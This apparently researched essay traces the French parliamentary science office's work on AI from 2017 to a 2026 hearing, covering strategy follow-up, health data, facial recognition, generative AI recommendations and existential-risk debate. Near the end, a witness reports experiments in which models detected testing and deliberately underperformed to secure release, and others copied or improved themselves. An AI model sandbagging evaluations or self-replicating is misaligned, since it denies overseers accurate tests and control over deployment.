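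Two later developments also cannot clearly be credited to the Office. The 2017 rapporteurs wanted any rules on AI to be European, and in 2019 the incoming president of the European Commission promised an AI law within her first hundred days. Nothing in the hearing connects the two, and Pailhès said the subject had not been on the Commission's agenda until then. Villani's own report recommended a coordinator for the strategy. No such post is among the 15 proposals in de Ganay's report, although Villani's opening remarks at the hearing can be read as crediting that report with the idea.

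### Following up after eighteen months

Members had long known that the Office was bad at following up its work. At the July 2017 meeting, the senator Catherine Procaccia complained that the Office published reports and then lost interest in them. According to OPECST, de Ganay also asked for more systematic follow-up of the AI proposals. In April 2018 he suggested that the Office monitor the new strategy, especially its funding. Villani agreed, because evaluating research policy was part of the Office's job.

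The result was a hearing of about two hours with Pailhès on 26 September 2019. The attendance list in OPECST's minutes includes six of its 36 members. The only deputies among them were de Ganay and Villani, who had each written one of the reports behind the strategy.

Pailhès tracked the strategy in a colour-coded spreadsheet of about sixty rows. He acknowledged that it showed whether ministries had launched what they had promised, but not whether France was getting better at AI. He was still developing ways to measure that progress, starting with research, where publications and conferences are relatively easy to count.

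Villani's questions were well aimed because he knew exactly what he had recommended. He established that the government was not tracking private investment in AI and could not say whether a new law letting public researchers work half-time for a company had slowed their departure. The environment was one of the four priority sectors, but the ministry had not yet presented its data strategy. Villani concluded that everything was progressing, though unevenly, and that the government had good figures for money and institutions but poor ones for people. He also wanted the government to measure France against its competitors. Pailhès had quoted a press estimate that the Chinese government was investing $13.5 billion over three years.

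This scrutiny was useful, but the plan's author was checking on its delivery, and nobody asked whether it was the right plan. Nobody raised the loss of control of AI systems either, although the 2017 report had called for more research on it. Pailhès raised a risk to AI itself, that people might find it did not work and move on to another technology.

At the hearing, Procaccia recalled that a number of members had thought de Ganay and Gillot's subject too theoretical and futuristic, although the vote of March 2017 had been unanimous. By 2019 she had come to see it as the kind of question the Office existed to consider.

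### Medicine, health data and faces

The Office's other work on AI dealt with particular uses, most often medicine. When Villani presented his report, Senator Florence Lassarade, a doctor, asked whether chatbots would one day diagnose and prescribe on their own, and whether this would endanger patients. According to OPECST, Villani replied, without naming a study, that in cancer diagnosis algorithms were already about as reliable as doctors on well-studied test cases, and that the two together came close to 100%. His answer has the same weakness as the chess claim that had convinced the 2017 rapporteurs, because the doctor has less to add as the machine improves.

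Later in 2018 the deputy Jean-François Eliaou and the senator Annie Delmont-Koropoulis evaluated the 2011 bioethics law for the Office, and their study covered AI in medicine. Parliament passed a new bioethics law on 29 June 2021, and President Macron signed it on 2 August. It requires health professionals who use a medical device based on machine learning from large amounts of data to make sure that the patient knows this and, where relevant, is told how the result was interpreted. The professionals involved must have access to the patient's data and the results. The designers must ensure that users can understand how the system works.

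That last duty is the most demanding, since de Ganay and Gillot had described the opacity of deep learning as an entirely unsolved problem. A designer can explain what a system was trained on and how often it is wrong, but may not be able to explain why it flagged a particular scan. The new law came three years after the Office's evaluation, but this does not show that the evaluation led to the law.

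In 2019 the Office turned to AI and health data. Villani had already set out the main argument for sharing such data. One person's medical file is of little use to researchers unless they can compare it with many others. But people will share their files only if they trust whoever holds them, so he saw strict data protection as a condition of sharing.

The government responded with the Health Data Hub, a platform through which researchers and companies could apply to use medical data. By the time of the 2019 hearing, it had secured about €80 million and chosen six pilot projects. Pailhès's favourite came from Vidal, a company that supplies drug information to doctors. Vidal wanted to search the national health insurance database for cases in which drug interactions had caused problems, so that the warnings doctors see in prescribing software would match the real risk.

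Villani supported the hub and had argued in the Assembly over its legal status, but he was impatient with the slogan of "opening" health data. He told OPECST that the word meant little until the state had settled who would contribute data, what users would pay and who would regulate them. Pailhès replied that the government was running the pilots first and would base its rules on what it learned from them. This was quick, but the first projects would start before the rules were complete.

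In 2019 the deputy Didier Baichère wrote a scientific note on facial recognition. The technology can check that someone is who they claim to be by comparing their face with a single stored image, as when a phone unlocks. It can also search for an unknown face among thousands or millions of others, which is far more intrusive, and even a low error rate can then produce many false matches. Operators choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and a stricter setting reduces false matches but misses more people it should recognise. Error rates can also be higher for some groups if the training data contain too few examples of them. Villani had warned the Office in 2018 that biased data make a system less accurate as well as less fair.

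Baichère called for a legal framework for trials, a more specific demand for law than any in the 2017 proposals. It was still compatible with the reluctance to restrict research expressed in those proposals, because such a framework can permit experiments as well as limit them.

In 2023 the Office marked its fortieth anniversary with a debate on whether AI was a threat. Its rapporteurs had hoped to demystify that question in 2017.

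## The 2024 report on generative AI and the hearing of April 2026

The anniversary also led to a new study. In July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's public release, the Bureaus of both chambers asked the Office to examine the latest developments in AI. The chambers' presidents, Yaël Braun-Pivet and Gérard Larcher, initiated this rare joint referral.

The Office named four rapporteurs from four parties, a man and a woman from each chamber. The deputies were Alexandre Sabatou, of the Rassemblement national, and Huguette Tiegna, of President Macron's party. The senators were Patrick Chaize, of Les Républicains, and Corinne Narassiguin, a Socialist. Tiegna lost her seat in July 2024, after Macron dissolved the Assembly. Only sitting members may sign a report, so this one carries three names. The Office adopted it unanimously on 28 November 2024, though OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT,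 et après ? »* (2024) lists only ten of the 36 members as present, including the three rapporteurs.

### How generative AI works, and what it may change

In *ChatGPT, et après ?*, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) devote the first 120 pages to history and technology. They distinguish two traditions: symbolic AI, which deduces answers from logical rules, and connectionist AI, which uses layers of simple calculations known as artificial neurons to find statistical patterns in large amounts of data.

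ChatGPT belongs to the connectionist tradition. Its language model splits text into small pieces, called tokens, and turns each one into a list of numbers. An "attention mechanism" then adjusts those numbers according to the surrounding tokens to account for context. This design, the Transformer, dates from 2017. A company first trains a general "foundation model" and then adjusts it for a particular use, such as conversation. The European Union's AI Act treats the two separately, with one set of rules for uses of AI, based on their risk, and another for models, based on their power.

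The rapporteurs note that language models present falsehoods as fact, reproduce biases, consume a great deal of energy and remain as opaque as the systems of 2017. One partial remedy is to have the model look up documents in a database before it answers, and another is to combine language models with symbolic AI. The rapporteurs write that "AI without logic is only an illusion of intelligence", adapting a line from Rabelais. They also correctly expected more from agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions on their own.

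The 2024 report is noncommittal about AI's effect on the economy. Studies of its effect on growth disagreed, and the French Treasury thought it was too early to give figures. On jobs, the report found a consensus that AI would change people's tasks more than it would replace people. That looks less secure now, at least for programmers. In OPECST's *Où va l'IA ?* (2026), the transcript of the April hearing, Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria reports that some senior developers hardly write code any more. He also cites a US Federal Reserve report on how AI is affecting the recruitment of young programmers.

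The rapporteurs worry more about culture. American companies dominate generative AI and their models favour English, so the rapporteurs fear for other languages and want models trained on French sources. That fear is plausible. They also warn that systems built on induction, or generalising from examples, will lead the whole planet to think inductively and neglect deduction. This is unconvincing, because people do not adopt a machine's method of calculation by reading its answers. Their argument about copyright is stronger. They point out that, without clear rules, judges will have to decide whether companies may train models on protected works and who owns what the models produce.

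### A strategy without a pilot

The rapporteurs compare France's AI strategy with six others in the European Union and eleven elsewhere, from the United States and China to Israel and the United Arab Emirates. France does badly in the comparison. They cite a 2023 report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, which found that the country had kept falling behind since 2018. The national coordinator had no real authority, and the post was repeatedly vacant. Nobody was really in charge of the strategy, which followed the president's announcements. The French supercomputer Jean Zay was due to have 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, when Elon Musk's company xAI already had 100,000 in a single machine.

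A government commission had proposed spending €27 billion on AI over five years. Its co-chairs, the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, presented their conclusions to the Office and the Senate's foresight delegation on 26 March 2024 (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). The rapporteurs thought the state was unlikely to find that much money. In May 2024 Macron announced €400 million for nine centres of excellence, including the four institutes created under the 2018 strategy.

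They found more to admire abroad. In the Netherlands, researchers can spend three to five years in a company and then return to a university, and a public-private coalition works through seven regional centres. Finland teaches AI to the general public. Spain's programme devotes substantial effort to language and culture.

The rapporteurs also counted about ten projects for governing AI worldwide, by bodies including the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the BRICS countries and the World Economic Forum. They considered this far too many. The Council of Europe had gone furthest legally by adopting a binding treaty in May 2024, but critics complained that the treaty let each state choose whether to apply it to private companies.

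### The 18 recommendations

Five of the recommendations were for the AI summit that France was to host in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit followed others in Britain and South Korea that had focused on safety.

In the first, the rapporteurs want the participants to endorse a "cross-cutting" view of AI and drop the approach "exclusively focused on risks". They would also add education and digital sovereignty to the programme. The word "exclusively" is unfair to the British summit, since the rapporteurs themselves list showing the benefits of AI among its five aims. Just before the vote, Daniel Salmon, an ecologist senator, objected that readers might think the Office wanted to hide the risks, but he still voted for the report. Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who chairs the Office, replied that the report was balanced and did not neglect the risks.

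The second recommendation is to put the world governance of AI under a single organisation, the UN, on the grounds that only the UN has full legitimacy. Narassiguin admitted to her colleagues that no binding framework would emerge soon, because China and the United States had conflicting interests. Sabatou also preferred the UN because he thought early European rules handicapped European companies.

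The third is to begin a worldwide regulatory framework that covers the whole production chain, from chips to applications, and draws on the work of the OECD and the EU. This is hard to reconcile with the rapporteurs' opinion that the EU's rules are complex and do little for innovation. The fourth is a European research and industrial partnership on AI, with at least France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain. The fifth would put a deputy and a senator on the summit's steering committee.

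The other 13 concern national policy and aim mainly at independence. The rapporteurs call for a self-sufficient French or European industry at every stage of production (no. 6), because they consider a good AI at home better than a very good one abroad. To support this industry, they want to bring companies and researchers together in regional hubs (12). They would also revive Confiance.ai (13), a programme to help industry use trustworthy AI that cost the state only €3.75 million a year before it ended in 2024, and fund public research into a variety of techniques (14). They also want France to defend its interests in the committees that write technical standards, where European countries sometimes rely on experts from American or Chinese companies (15).

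The signatories disagreed about what independence meant. Sabatou wanted France to do as much as possible alone, as it had with nuclear power and high-speed trains. Narassiguin thought that Europe was the right scale and that France should look for niches, as the Dutch had. The phrase "French or European" covers both positions, which no doubt made it easier for both to sign, but the two would lead to very different budgets.

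For the public, the rapporteurs want AI training from school to working life (9), support for workers as the technology spreads (10) and national talks between unions, employers and the state (11). They also want French-language databases under sovereign control (16) and a reform of intellectual property (17). They say the government should give its AI policy clear objectives, funding and means of evaluation (7) and run it from the highest level (8).

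Finally, they want the Office itself to monitor and regularly evaluate that policy (18). They note that the Assembly's law committee had already proposed this in a report, probably *Les défis de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (Pradal and Rambaud, 2024), on personal data and AI-generated content.

### What came of them

The Paris summit was broader than its predecessors, as the rapporteurs had wanted. But Macron had already chosen five themes, including work, culture and AI in the public interest, before the Office voted on its recommendation. About sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, although the United States and Britain refused. The UN has not become the sole authority on AI.

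In France, officials told the Office in 2026 about several measures that resemble its recommendations. The government launched the "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI") plan in July 2025 to spread the technology among companies. AI Factory France, part of a European programme, began offering shared access to computing power, data and training the same year. Nine university clusters were also operating, though these had been announced in May 2024. According to OPECST, none of the officials credited it with any of these measures.

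More surprisingly, none of the members asked what had become of the 18 recommendations, although two of the three rapporteurs were chairing the discussion. The Office had asked to be put in charge of monitoring AI policy, but it did not need that role to ask an economy ministry official who was present about the recommendations.

Sorbonne University's AI centre posted the Office's summary of the report in English in December 2024, under the title *Parliamentary report* (2024). Jean Ponce, a computer scientist at the École normale supérieure and New York University and a witness at the 2026 hearing, thought the summary very well done but said it was false that industry dominated AI research, at least in computer vision and robotics, the fields he knew best. He accepted that universities had trouble obtaining the computing power for large language models.

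Gerbeau backed him with examples. One team at Inria had invented Gaussian splatting, now a world standard in computer graphics, and another had built weather models comparable to those of Google and Huawei with far fewer resources. Ponce's correction is sound, but it does not refute the rapporteurs' claim about generative AI, the subject they had been asked to study. The correction also matters for policy, because a government that believes its universities have already lost may stop funding the fields where they lead.

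### General AI and existential risk

Sabatou and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that could perform any human cognitive task, and the singularity as the point at which it overtakes people. They conclude that AGI is possible but not certain, the singularity less likely, and a risk to humanity's existence less likely still. This is more cautious than the 2017 verdict that any threat in the short or medium term was pure fantasy. But readers learn little from this ranking about how likely each event is. If each event depends on the one before, the probabilities must fall whether they start at 90% or at 1%, and the rapporteurs never give a starting figure.

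They are also undecided about timing. They write that no rational analysis supports a prediction of AGI in the short or medium term. On the next page, they say its arrival becomes "fairly probable" if scaling laws hold, that is, if models keep improving as developers add data and computing power. Siméon Campos of SaferAI had shown them a projection of that computing power up to 2032. They contrast this projection with press reports from November 2024 that OpenAI's next model was improving less than earlier ones had. Sam Altman, the company's head, denied those reports.

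Yann LeCun, then at Meta, told the rapporteurs that AI was still very far from having common sense, understanding time and the physical world, or doing complex planning. He saw no obstacle to AGI in the long run but thought that the Transformer did little to bring it closer. At the 2026 hearing, Sabatou recalled that LeCun had illustrated this by saying that researchers who kept digging would eventually hit a layer of granite.

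According to Sabatou, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had thought that AGI could come very soon. The 2024 chapter on existential risk says only that he called himself "agnostic" about it. Both can be true, since someone who does not know when AGI will come may well think it could be soon. But legislators needed to hear the more alarming part of his opinion.

The rapporteurs sort opinion into three camps. "Techno-pessimists" believe in an existential risk and want either a moratorium on research or the technological enhancement of humans. "Moderate pessimists" such as Bengio want precautions because the future is uncertain. "Techno-optimists" such as LeCun prefer to deal with present difficulties, an approach the rapporteurs consider best suited to realistic politics.

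The rapporteurs' own evidence contradicts the scheme. They give Bengio as the model of a moderate, but they also name him among the signatories of the March 2023 petition for a moratorium, which they present as a pessimist cause. They say that pessimists consider the existential risk certain, but most worried researchers claim much less than that. They spend several pages on transhumanism and on Musk's commercial reasons for wanting his competitors to pause, but his motives, like the funding that troubled the 2017 rapporteurs, do not settle whether the risk is real. They also quote a warning from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that with superintelligence the "wrong hands" might belong to the technology itself, but they do not answer it.

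In the debate before the vote, Joël Bruneau, a deputy, asked whether AI was really a tool, since people had always kept control of their tools and an AI might command itself. Narassiguin replied that it was still a tool, that the question would return with AGI, and that other risks were more urgent. OPECST also records her view that a moratorium was "totally illusory", because any company on the planet can invest in AI.

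### The experts' answer to the granite

On 2 April 2026, the Office held a public hearing on where AI was going. Piednoir opened it by saying that the 2024 report had predicted some recent developments but that others were arriving faster than members had imagined. Sabatou then asked the first panel whether progress would reach a limit.

Nobody could tell him, but the witnesses agreed that it had not slowed since 2024. Patrick Pérez, head of the research laboratory Kyutai, said that in one year language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields. He gave two reasons. "Reasoning" models take time before answering and break a hard question into simpler ones. Models can also now use outside tools, such as calculators, other programs and other AIs. Together these changes were turning chatbots into agents.

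The most striking testimony was about mathematics. Gerbeau said that AI had gone from student level to researcher level within a year, and that some colleagues now obtained in hours proofs that would have taken them weeks. Leading mathematicians were combining AI with proof assistants, programs that check every step of an argument. Piednoir, a former mathematics teacher, thought that AI might help to prove some very old conjectures. LeCun may still be right that language models alone will not lead to AGI, but the forecast that advances would be much smaller in the following years has held up badly.

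Several witnesses refused to describe any of this as reasoning. Raja Chatila, the roboticist who had advised the 2017 rapporteurs and now sits on the Office's scientific council, called it a kind of illusion. Laurent Simon, a professor at Bordeaux, compared it to a novel in which a character spells out his thoughts, and pointed out that a model can reason wrongly and still reach the right conclusion. This is a good reason not to trust a model's explanation of itself, but it doesn't justify discounting what the model can do, because a proof that passes every check is correct however the machine found it.

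Simon's own proposal depends on this. A language model would translate a precise question, for example about drug interactions, into a formal language. The user would approve the translation, a symbolic program would deduce the answer, and the language model would put the answer into words. This is close to the combination the 2024 rapporteurs had hoped for. The philosopher Daniel Andler, another member of the scientific council, was sceptical because symbolic AI had failed fifty years earlier on the problems Simon now hoped to solve. Simon conceded that nobody could describe the whole world formally and claimed only that a formal description was possible for narrow questions.

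Sabatou also asked, teasingly, whether French enthusiasm for "frugal" AI was an excuse for Europe's lack of money. The panel denied it. Pérez said a robot or a car needs a small model on board, and Gerbeau said Inria had found ways to run some robotics calculations on ordinary processors at a hundredth of the cost. But Simon acknowledged that the first stage of training a language model cannot be frugal, and that is the stage where the American companies are furthest ahead.

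### Dangers, and who was in the room

The second panel was mostly about business. Alexis Bacot, of the economy ministry, said that 26% of small and medium-sized firms used AI in 2025, twice the share a year earlier. The exception was Arthur Grimonpont, of the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, who described four risks that count as systemic under the EU's AI Act.

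The first risk was the manipulation of information by synthetic content, some of it from fake accounts run by AI agents. The second was biological and chemical. General-purpose models had reached an advanced level in virology, so people without years of training might develop a pathogen. Grimonpont said that biosecurity experts thought AI had already made a man-made pandemic five times as likely. He did not name their study, and the figure can only be a judgement, since there is no record of such pandemics to count. The third was cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids and transport. The fourth was the behaviour of the models. In experiments, some had recognised that they were being tested and deliberately done badly when a high score might have prevented their release. Others had copied or improved themselves.

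This last point answers the 2024 rapporteurs' charge that pessimists merely project human qualities onto machines. A model that underperforms in a test is a practical problem for anyone who relies on the test, whatever is happening inside the model.

Grimonpont made three recommendations. Europe should enforce its existing laws, including its rules for online platforms, under which it had so far imposed only one fine, of €120 million on X. Governments should make their large investments in AI conditional on systems being safe and reliable. They should also negotiate a binding treaty, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to ban uses and capabilities of AI that pose unacceptable risks across borders. The treaty is the hardest to achieve, because inspectors can find a uranium plant more easily than they can establish what a model can do. Attaching conditions to investment would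 cost little and is within France's power.

Narassiguin responded that existential risks, much discussed when generative AI first appeared, "remain very present", but that people had largely set them aside to concentrate on the short-term risks of everyday use. She presented this as a summary of what the panel had told her, but it is notable because, as a rapporteur in 2024, she had called the other risks more urgent. Her next question moved the discussion to digital sovereignty.

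Piednoir was blunter. He was convinced that nobody could stop AI. He thought Parliament should try to understand it and set what limits it could, notably against the plundering of personal data and breaches of copyright, but that "wanting to go further would be illusory". He did not explain why. Daniel Salmon had pointed out in 2024 that countries had managed to impose limits on genetics, and Grimonpont was not asking anyone to stop AI altogether.

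Piednoir recalled that a video about a paperclip factory, brought up when the Office examined the 2024 report, had made a strong impression on members. It draws on a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The machine is frightening because it is extremely good at pursuing a badly chosen goal. Chatila, however, remarked that the example showed what a stupid AI could do, and Piednoir agreed that it was a caricature.

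Andler spoke last and criticised the hearing. He said that everyone invited was interested in AI, knew it fairly well and supported its development, so they tended to convince one another that it would work and that progress was inevitable. He was largely right about the guest list. The other speakers came from research, government and business associations, and only Grimonpont's organisation worked mainly on the dangers. Andler added that nobody fully understands how large language models work, so nobody can know how they will develop or what all their risks are. He asked the Office to hear from people with dissenting views.
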